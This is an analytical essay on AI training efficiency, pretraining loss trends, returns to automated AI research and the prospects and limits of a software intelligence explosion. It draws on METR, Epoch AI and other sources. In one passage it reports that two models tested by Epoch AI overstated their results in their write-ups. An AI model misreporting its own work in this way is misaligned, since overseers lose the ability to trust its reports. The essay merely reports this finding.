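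Other reasons are possible. Only a few models with the new pretraining have come out, so a break in the scores may take longer to detect. The two indices also depend on benchmarks with enough hard questions, and Kinniment and colleagues report that relevant capabilities are getting harder to measure. A model that solves open mathematical problems may gain little on a test where its predecessor already scored near the maximum. KIberblick cites METR's estimate that the length of tasks AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate now doubles about every 3.6 months. That is fast, but the estimate doesn't show whether the pace changed when the loss did.

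Tests that forbid written reasoning could check METR's idea. If the idea is right, scores on these tests should follow pretraining loss much more closely than the indices do, with OpenAI's models improving little from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 and quickly after that. Redwood Research's measurements of models working without written reasoning are the closest available, but a proper test would need separate results for OpenAI's models.

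### What loss against training compute would show

Raschka takes OpenAI's chart as evidence that pretraining never plateaued and was just boring because attention had moved to reasoning. He is right that the method still had room to improve, but "never plateaued" is too generous a description of OpenAI's published losses between 2023 and 2025, which barely moved. He also says he would love to see the same chart plotted against training compute instead of time, and that chart would be much more informative.

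A flat loss can hide a large gain from technique. If a company trains one model to a loss of 0.90 with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and another to the same loss two years later with 4 × 10²⁴, a chart of loss over time shows no progress, although technique has improved fivefold. Something like this may have happened at OpenAI. At launch, GPT-4o cost a sixth as much per input token as GPT-4 had, with about the same loss. Prices reflect the cost of running a model more than the cost of training it, but a much cheaper model that predicts equally well is more likely a sign of better technique than of stagnation.

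A falling loss is just as ambiguous. Take the case in which the irreducible loss is 0.5 and the exponent 0.1, and suppose that 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP gives a loss of 0.90. With unchanged techniques, reaching 0.76 would take 74 times as much compute, or about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The compute OpenAI actually used would show what caused the improvement:

| Compute used to reach 0.76 (FLOP) | Increase in compute | Gain from technique |
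|---|---|---|
| 1.5 × 10²⁷ | 74× | None |
| 3 × 10²⁶ | 15× | 5× |
| 1 × 10²⁶ | 5× | 15× |

The fall on the chart is the same in all three rows. In the first row, OpenAI just built a much larger model. In the last, most of the progress came from technique, so the claim that only small tweaks remained would be badly wrong.

Compute figures would leave some uncertainty. They would need to include the compute used to write synthetic text and run teacher models. Otherwise, part of the growth in compute would look like better technique. Results from several models of different sizes trained with each year's methods would be more useful, since some changes help more at large scale. OpenAI and Anthropic train such series of smaller models to forecast the results of their largest runs, so they probably already have most of these measurements.

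## What additional research effort yields

Two years of saved-up research may explain much of the fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026, but that research took a growing company a lot of work. Whether technique has reached diminishing returns depends partly on how much work each new improvement takes.

In most industries, ideas get harder to find. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites research on fields from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has required ever more research effort. AI companies have supplied that extra effort so far. The leading laboratories' staff grew by a factor of 2 to 3 a year from 2023 to 2025, and the world's AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year.

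### How researchers estimate r

If efficiency and cumulative research effort have both grown at steady rates, researchers can estimate r, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of effort, as

r = ln(yearly growth in efficiency) / ln(yearly growth in research effort)

where each growth figure is a factor, such as 3 for a tripling. The formula uses yearly effort instead of the cumulative total because, when effort grows by a constant factor each year, the total soon grows by the same factor.

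Research effort consists of staff, compute for experiments, and compute to run AI systems that help with research. Cunningham and colleagues calculate its growth by averaging the logarithmic growth rates of these parts, weighted by spending. If a company spends a third of its research budget on staff, whose number grows 2.5-fold a year, and the rest on compute, which grows 3.3-fold, its research effort grows about 3-fold a year.

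If research effort triples each year, r is 0.5 when efficiency grows by a factor of 1.73 a year and 2 when it grows by a factor of 9. In both cases, progress is steady as long as people do the research and their effort keeps tripling.

The difference matters once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of hardware. Suppose each doubling of efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers. With r = 0.5, cumulative research must quadruple for efficiency to double. If the first doubling takes the total from 1 unit to 4, the next takes it from 4 to 16, which is four times as much work, so twice as many researchers need twice as long to do it. With r = 2, cumulative research must grow by a factor of only 1.41 for efficiency to double. Each doubling takes 1.41 times as much work as the last, and twice as many researchers finish it in 71% of the time.

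| r | First doubling (months) | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 24 | 48 | 96 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 12 | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 |

Above r = 1, progress keeps accelerating without new hardware, which people call a software intelligence explosion. In the bottom row, all future doublings together take 41 months. Below r = 1, progress continues but slows down.

### The published estimates

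According to Epoch AI, published estimates of r range from below 1 to above 1, and each is very uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues set r to 1 because they take both efficiency and research effort to have tripled each year.

Much of the spread comes from disagreement over how fast efficiency has grown. If research effort triples each year, the growth rates from earlier in this account imply these values:

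| Basis for the efficiency estimate | Growth in efficiency per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss, with Whitfill's full correction for bias | 1.13× | 0.1 |
| NanoGPT speedrun, with data held fixed | 1.6× | 0.4 |
| Pretraining loss, without the correction | 3× | 1.0 |
| Benchmark capability | 6× | 1.6 |
| Anson Ho's guess for all training | 10× | 2.1 |

Several earlier analyses of the intelligence explosion assumed that efficiency grew threefold a year. Ho thinks this was too low and that correcting it makes an explosion look much more likely. But he is unsure how fast efficiency grew before the recent rise of post-training. If the tenfold annual rate is new, it may partly reflect a recent jump in research effort, and dividing it by the older growth rate of effort would overstate r.

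Research effort has almost certainly jumped on at least one measure. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started below 1%, so it had little weight in the average at first. But if internal coding by AI made up even 5% of research spending over those months, total effort would have grown about 37% faster in logarithmic terms. The same gain in efficiency would then imply an r about a quarter lower.

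### Correcting for growth in training compute

The estimates of r also include gains from techniques that help more in larger training runs. Part of those gains came from growth in training compute, which an AI research workforce on fixed hardware would not have.

Davidson uses invented numbers to show how large the error might be. Suppose a company trains its best model of 2025 with 10²⁵ FLOP and its best model of 2026, using new techniques, with 3 × 10²⁵. The usual measure of the improvement is how much compute the 2025 recipe would need to match the 2026 model. To remove the effect of scale, the company should instead train a smaller model using the 2026 recipe and 2025's compute, then ask how much compute the 2025 recipe would need to match it.

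| Where the company tests the 2026 recipe | Compute for the 2026 recipe (FLOP) | Compute for the 2025 recipe to match it (FLOP) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| At its own scale | 3 × 10²⁵ | 10 × 10²⁵ | 3.3× |
| At 2025's scale | 1 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 2.5× |

On a logarithmic scale, the corrected gain is 76% of the original, so r falls by about a quarter. Davidson calls the effect small and doubts that it would hold back an intelligence explosion much. But how much it matters depends on the starting value of r. The same correction would lower an estimate of 2 to about 1.5, still well above the threshold, but would lower an estimate of 1.2 to about 0.9, which is below it.

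The correction is also larger when the comparison covers more time. In another of Davidson's invented examples, mixture-of-experts gives a gain of 1.1× in training runs of 10²⁰ FLOP and 4× in runs of 10²⁵. A company that discovered it at the smaller scale and measured it at the larger one would overstate the logarithm of the gain more than tenfold. Companies that compare each new model with recent methods avoid most of this error. Many public estimates cover five to ten years of rapid compute growth, so they probably need a larger correction than a company's internal figures.

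In the early version of their study, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, Gundlach and colleagues estimated that pretraining efficiency grew each year by a factor of about 1.5 in small models and 2.5 at the frontier. If research effort tripled each year, r would be about 0.4 for small models and 0.8 at the frontier.

Ho thinks that gains from better data may depend less on training compute, so AI systems might keep improving on fixed hardware by building better environments for reinforcement learning. But some data improvements could also depend on scale. After considering these effects, he thought an intelligence explosion was less likely than he had before, though he did not rule it out.

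### When better algorithms stop helping

In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which progress would stall without more training compute. The usual model is

capability = A × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms always help in this model. The contrasting model is

capability = min(A, T) × T

where min(A, T) is whichever of the two is smaller. Suppose T is 100. Improving A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but improving A from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing, because there isn't enough compute to use the better algorithms. If T then rises to 1,000, capability jumps to 1,000,000.

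In this model, a company that automated its research might quickly discover excellent algorithms but not benefit from them until it built more data centres. Cunningham and colleagues don't claim that AI works this way. AI researchers with a fixed amount of compute could look for techniques that suit that amount, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

### Whether the feedback loop sustains itself

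An r above 1 leads to an explosion only if research effort rises in proportion to efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues drop that assumption and ask how much a more capable model actually adds to research. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index and follow one extra point around the loop:

1. The extra point makes research more productive by some percentage.
2. More productive research raises efficiency. With r = 1, a 15% increase in research effort eventually raises efficiency by about 15%.
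3. Higher efficiency raises capability. Across past models, ten times the effective compute has added about 15 points, so a 15% increase in efficiency adds about one point.

The loop therefore sustains itself if each point makes research at least 15% more productive. At the time of the study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. To meet this threshold, switching to Opus 4.8 would have had to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

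The study estimates that the actual productivity gain has been about 9% per point. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher, and by April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about 4 times as productive. A 9% gain per point compounds to a factor of 4 over 16 points.

The figure of 4 is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and staff time is only one part of research effort. If the true factor were 2, each point would have added only about 4%. But 9% is an average, and recent points have probably added more than earlier ones.

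The threshold is just as uncertain, because it depends on r. If efficiency grows tenfold a year while effort triples, as Ho's guess would imply, r is 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7%, so a gain of 9% per point would be enough. The study's conclusion that the loop is still too weak therefore depends on its choice of threefold annual growth in efficiency, as well as on its measure of AI's help.

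A loop that passes the threshold may also fall below it again, a pattern Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose training has two necessary parts that each use half the compute, and AI researchers can improve only one of them. Making that part ten times as efficient cuts total compute to 55% of its original level, a 1.8-fold gain in efficiency. However much that part improves, the total gain stays below 2. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in making models faster to run, and less with new architectures.

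Tests on the NanoGPT speedrun show the same pattern on a small scale. AI agents found some improvements cheaply but stopped making much progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run, while people kept finding improvements at a labour cost of roughly $2,500 per 1%. Cunningham and colleagues compare an agent to an apple picker who quickly picks the apples within reach and gets little more when sent back to the same tree.

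### Compute for experiments

Research needs compute for experiments as well as for final training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 10% of its 2024 research compute for final training runs and the rest for experiments and other training. Researchers often need large experiments because small ones can mislead. Epoch AI reports that Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, said many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

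This limit is separate from the one created by techniques that work only in large models. Even if every new technique helped equally at all scales, a million AI researchers might still have to wait for chips to test their ideas.

How much this would slow them depends on whether extra thinking can replace experiments. In one simple model, research effort is the square root of labour multiplied by experiment compute. With compute fixed, 100 times as many researchers would increase research effort only tenfold. Doubling efficiency, and with it the number of AI researchers, would raise research effort by only 41%, so r would have to exceed 2 instead of 1 for progress to keep accelerating. If each researcher instead needed a fixed amount of compute to do anything useful, extra researchers would contribute nothing. More efficient training could ease the problem by reducing the compute some experiments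 need.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to find out which is closer to the truth by studying how AI companies changed their mix of staff and compute as the relative prices changed. Cunningham and colleagues call the results inconclusive. They suggest that companies experiment by giving teams random amounts of staff and compute, or at least ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice as much of either.

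### Dividing research among many workers

Even with enough chips, research could still be limited by how much of it can be done in parallel. A factory with twice the workers and machines can make twice as many goods by doing everything twice, but a second research team that repeats the first team's work adds almost nothing (Trammell 2026, *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Epoch AI). Extra researchers help only if they can do different useful things at the same time and combine the results.

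AI research has two obstacles of this kind. Experiments take time because many calculations must wait for earlier ones to finish. More chips let a company run more experiments at once but don't make each one much shorter. Researchers also have to coordinate, by dividing up the promising directions, avoiding repeated work and learning from one another's results. AI systems that do research should be easier to coordinate than people, since they can start with identical knowledge and share their records directly. But identical researchers share the same blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

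At any moment, then, a company can use only so much research effort productively. Better tools raise that limit, as software that coordinates teams of AI agents has done. What happens after automation depends on how quickly the limit rises:

- If it rises at least as fast as the number of AI researchers, the standard analysis of r still holds.
- If it rises more slowly than that but faster than the technology itself improves, an explosion still occurs but takes longer.
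- If it rises only fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automation may make progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

If r is below 1, research on fixed inputs does not explode in this model either. If r is above 1, we also need to know how fast the limit rises, which hardly anyone has studied. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a problem such as the NanoGPT speedrun for a fixed time, to see when extra agents stop helping.

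*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* reaches a similar conclusion based on how long each cycle of the loop takes. Growth can become infinite in a finite time only if the cycle time shrinks rapidly toward zero. In the example with r = 2, the eighth doubling of efficiency would take about a month, but the largest training runs take three or four months. Unless companies can make these runs much shorter, or improve their AI researchers without new runs, progress would stop accelerating at that rate well before the 41 months were over, though it could still be extremely fast.

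### What has happened at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most detailed evidence on what AI help has done in practice. METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks in 2026, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's capabilities index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did in the previous year and a half, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the increase in speed, which would mean that AI alone sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7.

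Other ways of analysing the scores give results from 1.1 to 2.9 times. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4 times. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Including internal models also makes a difference. Mowshowitz thinks that someone who looked only at released models could reasonably have seen a single jump in early 2026 and no lasting change of pace.

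The most direct evidence on diminishing returns is not public. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR states in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it.

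A few months earlier, in August 2026, Anthropic was more cautious, reporting that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

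If overall progress did double, AI must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. The argument has three steps:

1. Progress comes from training compute as well as technique. If growth in compute didn't speed up, technique must have improved more than twice as fast. Cotra estimates 2 to 3 times, allowing for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up came from AI.
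2. Technique comes from experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, labour must have increased by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months, the same pace requires still more labour, perhaps 10 times the original amount.

The first step is demanding because technique has to supply all of the speedup. In the earlier example, effective compute grew by a factor of 12 a year, with a factor of 4 from training compute and 3 from technique. Doubling that pace means fitting two years of growth into one, which is a factor of 144. If training compute still grew by a factor of 4, technique would have to supply the remaining factor of 36, which is about 3.3 times as fast as before on a logarithmic scale.

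Cotra notes that a tenfold increase in labour is close to the increase of about twelvefold that Anthropic's staff informally report with internal models. The agreement is encouraging but not strong evidence, since such reports are often too high and the calculation depends on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally.

A rise in staff productivity from 4 to 12 times would meet Cunningham and colleagues' 15% threshold if it came from an improvement of about 7 points or less on the capabilities index. Research effort would also have to rise as much as staff productivity, but with scarce compute for experiments it would probably rise less.

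### Evidence from Google DeepMind and Epoch AI

Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code by October, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above that trend, and the company attributed the higher score to more compute and organizational investment.

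However, in an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind executive Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International. The pace may have changed in the weeks between the two statements, but an executive's remark is weaker evidence than a measured trend. AI can also be a major factor without speeding up progress, if its help only makes up for ideas getting harder to find.

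In October, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, 2026) tested whether AI could invent a training method on its own. It asked two models to match the gain from a recent human-developed method that neither model had seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of that gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, even though they already knew of the method.

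That result is consistent with METR's. Epoch AI tested models working alone on one original idea, while Anthropic's staff use AI to help with their own research and engineering. Benzinga reports that Claude writes most of the company's production code. Much of the progress in technique has come from small improvements, which need coding and testing more than originality. Some evidence suggests that AI helps with larger pieces of such work. Epoch AI found that contributors to OpenAI's programming tool Codex merged code that took very high effort on about 8% of working days by mid-2026, up from about 2% a year earlier. However, more code doesn't necessarily mean better models.

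### Naam's case for steep diminishing returns

The futurist Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argues that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Naam expects AI to keep improving very quickly compared with other technologies, but not to explode. In Naam's view, impressive figures for AI's contribution translate into much less actual progress, because real research is harder than benchmarks. Each further advance also takes exponentially more resources, so companies may need better AI just to maintain their current pace.

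Naam draws on Cunningham and colleagues' model but is much more pessimistic than they are. They estimate that the loop would have to be a little under twice as strong. If r and the link between compute and capability are the same in both, Naam's range implies that each point on the capabilities index adds 1.5 to 3% to research effort. Over the 16 points from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.8, AI would have raised total research effort by a factor of 1.3 to 1.6. That is plausible if staff greatly overrate AI's help and a shortage of compute for experiments limits what they can do with that help.

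Naam argued in the September essay that there were no signs of runaway acceleration. METR's November assessment is the best evidence against the low estimate. If experiments and labour are weighted equally, Cotra's labour figure of 10 times would multiply research effort by about 3.2, roughly double the top of Naam's range. But Cotra's figure refers to newer models, so part of the difference may be real growth in AI's usefulness since Opus 4.8. Cunningham and colleagues also expect AI's contribution per point to keep rising, in which case an average over past models would be a poor guide to the next ones.

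Naam and Cotra both expect ideas to get harder to find, and Cotra accepts that AI's help must keep growing just to hold progress at its new speed. They disagree about whether it will grow fast enough. A year of faster progress at Anthropic makes Naam's estimate of the loop look too low, but it doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself, because the company's training compute and staff were also growing.

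Companies could narrow the disagreement by publishing figures they probably already have. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to report how fast efficiency has grown since 2024 and how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI assistance. Davidson asks companies to test each year's recipe with the previous year's compute. Together, the figures and tests would give a much better estimate of r and show how much of the recent gain would remain if compute stopped growing.

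## How much further efficiency could rise

Even a precise estimate of how much research each efficiency gain requires would not show how many gains remain. If efficiency could rise only another tenfold, AI systems that automated their own development would soon exhaust the remaining gains. If it could rise a trillionfold, better technique could drive progress for decades after data centres stopped growing.

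### Why past rates don't reveal a ceiling

If efficiency triples every year, it rises 81-fold in four years and about 59,000-fold in ten. Suppose instead that it triples in the first year, but each later year's gain is a fifth smaller than the last on a logarithmic scale. The first four yearly factors are then 3, 2.4, 2.0 and 1.8. The logarithmic gains add up to five times the first year's, so efficiency can never rise by more than a factor of 3⁵, or 243.

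| Years | Steady gains | Shrinking gains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3× | 3× |
| 4 | 81× | 26× |
| 10 | 59,000× | 135× |
| 20 | 3.5 billion× | 228× |

Researchers can't tell these two paths apart with current data. Over four years, the second averages a gain of 2.25 times a year, and the published ranges, such as 1.5 to 64 times a year for pretraining, easily include both paths. The paths differ more clearly in the fourth year, when one gains 3 times and the other 1.8, but nobody has measured a single year's progress precisely enough to distinguish them.

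Progress can also stay steady until it is close to a ceiling. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord uses an S-shaped curve to show how rapid growth might end. Efficiency, A, grows at a proportional rate of k(1 − A/K), where K is the ceiling and k is the growth rate far below it. While A is much smaller than K, growth looks exponential. If efficiency initially triples each year, it still grows 2.8 times in the year it reaches a tenth of the ceiling, then 2.5, 2, 1.5 and 1.2 times in the next four years. Efficiency could therefore show no visible slowdown even if the ceiling is only ten times today's level.

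Some components have obvious limits. Cunningham and colleagues point out that software which uses 50% of a chip's peak speed can improve at most twofold. But a limit on one component is weak evidence about how far total efficiency can rise.

Some researchers use past gains as a guide to how much further efficiency could rise. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, estimates that efficiency has risen about 10,000-fold since 2014 and that another 10,000-fold rise is more likely than not. That is close to what one would guess without knowing anything about the ceiling, because if today is equally likely to be any point in the whole run of progress, there is an even chance that at least as much progress lies ahead as behind. The model caps further gains at 100,000-fold, which efficiency would reach in ten and a half years if it tripled every year, or in five years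 if it rose tenfold every year.

### Irreducible loss

The scaling law includes a lower limit on loss, called the irreducible loss. The usual interpretation is that part of any text is unpredictable, however good the predictor. Nobody can know which of two equally suitable words a writer chose, or the digits of an unfamiliar phone number. If one token in ten were a coin toss between two words and the rest were certain, the irreducible loss would be 0.1 × ln 2, or about 0.07.

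Researchers can't observe this randomness directly. They look for the constant that best fits a series of training runs, and very different constants can fit the same runs almost equally well. Here are two scaling laws that both start from a loss of 1:

| Training compute | No irreducible loss, exponent 0.05 | Irreducible loss of 0.3, exponent 0.078 |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 10× | 0.891 | 0.885 |
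| 1,000× | 0.708 | 0.708 |
| 1,000,000× | 0.501 | 0.538 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.3 |

Over the first thousandfold increase in compute, the two laws never differ by as much as 0.01. Only much larger training runs or very precise measurements could show which is right, so researchers have often left the constant out or assumed a value. The constant also depends on the text and the tokenizer, so a value that suits one collection of text can't be assumed for another. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 on its own code, so it evidently thinks the irreducible loss on that code is lower.

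Even a precise value for the irreducible loss would show only how good predictions can get, not how little compute a developer could need to reach a loss that models have already achieved. Whatever the value is, reaching GPT-4's loss of 0.91 might one day take a hundredth or a millionth of the compute that GPT-4 took.

The limit on how far loss can fall also doesn't set a clear ceiling on ability. Loss is an average over all tokens, and few of them depend on hard reasoning. Suppose one token in 1,000 is the answer to a difficult problem. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.01 has a loss of 4.6 on each of those tokens, and one that gives it 0.9 has a loss of 0.1. The second model's average loss is only 0.0045 lower, but it solves about 90% of the problems, compared with 1% for the first. Models tend to learn common patterns first, so the reducible loss that remains probably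 contains a growing share of such tokens. Small improvements in loss close to the limit could therefore bring large gains in ability.

Post-training adds ability without lowering the loss. Ivanov found that open models kept improving at a fixed loss, but about half as fast. The estimate was similar whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web text or other training data. Ivanov concludes that a cap on loss could at most halve the pace of AI progress, if the result also holds for the leading closed models. The same would apply to a natural limit on loss.

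### The compute in a human's learning

People learn a great deal from little compute, which gives a rough idea of how efficient AI training could become. The usual figure is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 estimate that a brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in the first 30 years of life, or roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) compares this with a future GPT-6 trained with 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times as much as GPT-4. If that model were as capable as a person, it would have learned 100,000 times less efficiently.

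OpenAI has since released GPT-6 but not its training compute. The true figure is almost certainly far below 10²⁹. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) rates the largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, as equal to 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so at 40% of peak, the whole site would need 100 days to perform 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The size of the gap depends heavily on which training run one compares with a person:

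| Training run | Compute (FLOP) | Multiple of a person's learning |
|---|---|---|
| Most Claude models released in 2026 | under 10²⁶ | under 100× |
| Largest pretraining run that Mohri and colleagues cite | about 5 × 10²⁶ | 500× |
| GPT-6 as MacAskill and Moorhouse imagined it | 10²⁹ | 100,000× |
| Tom Davidson's 2023 estimate for artificial general intelligence | 10³⁶ | 1 trillion× |

The gap measures efficiency only if the model and the person can do the same things. Models in 2026 solve mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades, but Ord lists continual learning, creativity and learning from few examples among the skills a model might lack even with excellent scores on current tests. If today's models are roughly as capable as a person overall, the gap between their training and human learning is a factor of 100 to 500. If they are less capable, the gap is larger,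 because present methods would need more compute to add the missing skills, if they could add them at all.

A common objection to the figure of 10²⁴ FLOP is that it leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that shaped the brain. Counting evolution would make human learning look far less efficient. The figures for AI also leave out the experiments that produced today's training methods, but evolution involved vastly more trials than AI research has. However, the human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, far too little to store what an adult knows, so evolution must mostly have supplied a good way of learning. Researchers could in principle find one too, though nobody knows how much searching that would take.

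Another objection is that the two kinds of learning are too different to compare. A child learns by moving, looking and asking questions, while a language model is trained on trillions of tokens covering nearly every subject. Some of that compute goes into learning things no single person knows. The brain also doesn't perform floating-point arithmetic, so its operation count is only a rough equivalent, and a method that suits neurons might be slow on a chip.

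Still, the brain is unlikely to be the best possible learner. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that it can't reuse one set of connections in many places, as neural networks on chips do. If the best balance between model size and data is the same for brains as for AI models, a brain should learn from about 10,000 times more data than a lifetime provides. Human learning therefore gives some reason to expect large gains in efficiency, but it doesn't establish how large they could be or guarantee that anyone will find them. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for an early plateau. If the plateau were equally likely to come at any doubling on the way to a 100,000-fold gain, the expected gain would be about eight doublings, or 300-fold.

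### Forethought's estimate of the physical limits

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which MacAskill co-wrote, takes the same factor of 100,000 and adds the room beyond human learning. Its estimate for software is about 12 factors of ten, from three steps:

1. Matching human learning would bring 5 factors of ten, again assuming that GPT-6 takes 10²⁹ FLOP.
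2. Learning better than a person would bring another 4 to 10.
3. The total is 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12.

The range of 4 to 10 factors of ten comes from *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025). The paper lists ways AI could learn more efficiently than a brain and gives a range for the gain from each. Better data, for example, might help by a factor of 3 to 300, and fundamental improvements to the learning algorithm by a factor of 3 to 30. Multiplying the lowest guesses gave 4 factors of ten and multiplying the highest gave 12, which Davidson and Houlden cut to 10 in case some gains overlapped.

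The first step already needs revising. If we replace the imagined GPT-6 with a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and suppose that the resulting model is about as capable as a person, matching human learning would bring fewer than 3 factors of ten. The midpoint then falls from 12 to just under 10. Even so, the room would be enormous compared with anything that technique has delivered so far:

| Room for improvement | Years to use it up at 3× a year | At 10× a year |
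|---|---|---|
| 100× | 4 | 2 |
| 100,000× | 10 | 5 |
| 10⁹× | 19 | 9 |
| 10¹²× | 25 | 12 |
| 10¹⁵× | 31 | 15 |

Davidson and Houlden used their range to forecast how large a software intelligence explosion would be, treating a factor of ten as about one year of recent AI progress. They gave it about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years.

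A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that the calculation is much more elaborate than its evidence can support. The commenter argued that known physical limits barely constrain how good a learning algorithm could be, and asked why the improvement should be 3 to 30 times and not 3 million. The commenter also noted that half the inputs to another part of the forecast were guesses by five employees of AI companies. Davidson replied that the process had some value, because the interviews with experts turned up several large improvements over the brain when they could have turned up none. But Davidson agreed that the limits were especially speculative, and that a fair range would be much wider and put more weight on very large intelligence explosions.

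The estimate could also be too high. Davidson points out that a gain of ten orders of magnitude would be more than machine learning has ever achieved and about as much as computing hardware has. Returns to research could, at any point along the way, fall below the level needed to sustain an intelligence explosion. Ord adds that even the best possible neural network might be far less efficient than another kind of system. Training data might also lack the information needed for some skills, particularly those that rely on knowledge people can't put into words. Researchers could reach one of these two limits long before the physical one, and nobody has estimated how far away either is.

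### How far compute can grow

The physical limits on hardware are also distant. Forethought starts from Landauer's limit, a law of physics under which ordinary computing can erase at most 3 × 10²⁰ bits per joule. At about 10 erasures per operation, that allows 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, about 3 million times what today's chips can do. Current kinds of chip could become only about 200 times more efficient. Building more chips and powering them with sunlight that reaches the Earth could increase total computing by a further factor of 300,000.

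Within this decade, the limits are more practical. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated the possible size of training runs lasting two to nine months. A single site with 1 to 5 gigawatts of power could support a run of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, or 500 to 15,000 times GPT-4's compute. A network of sites across the United States could draw on 2 to 45 gigawatts. According to the news site The Decoder, the study found that factories could supply the equivalent of 100 million H100s for training by 2030, enough for a run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and that data was the most uncertain constraint. Text was expected to run short in about five years if the trends of the time continued.

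Epoch AI's later report *AI in 2030* also concluded that growth in compute, investment, data, hardware and energy could continue to 2030. It named investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy as credible reasons for a slowdown.

Construction time was another. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* pointed out that larger clusters usually take longer to build. Elon Musk's xAI finished its first Colossus cluster, with over 100,000 H100s, in 122 days, but Epoch AI did not expect Meta's much larger Hyperion site until late 2029 or 2030. This concern has since eased. By November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that a gigawatt site takes about two years to build and expected Hyperion to have the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. By the same arithmetic as for Colossus 2, Hyperion could then perform a run of about 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP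 in 100 days, which is already within the range projected for 2030.

Epoch AI still expects the trends to continue through 2030, but its own figures show training compute growing faster than AI chip sales. Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If installed computing power also grew 2.5-fold a year, the share of it used by the largest training run would double each year. Starting from 1% of the world's AI chips, the largest run would need all of them within seven years.

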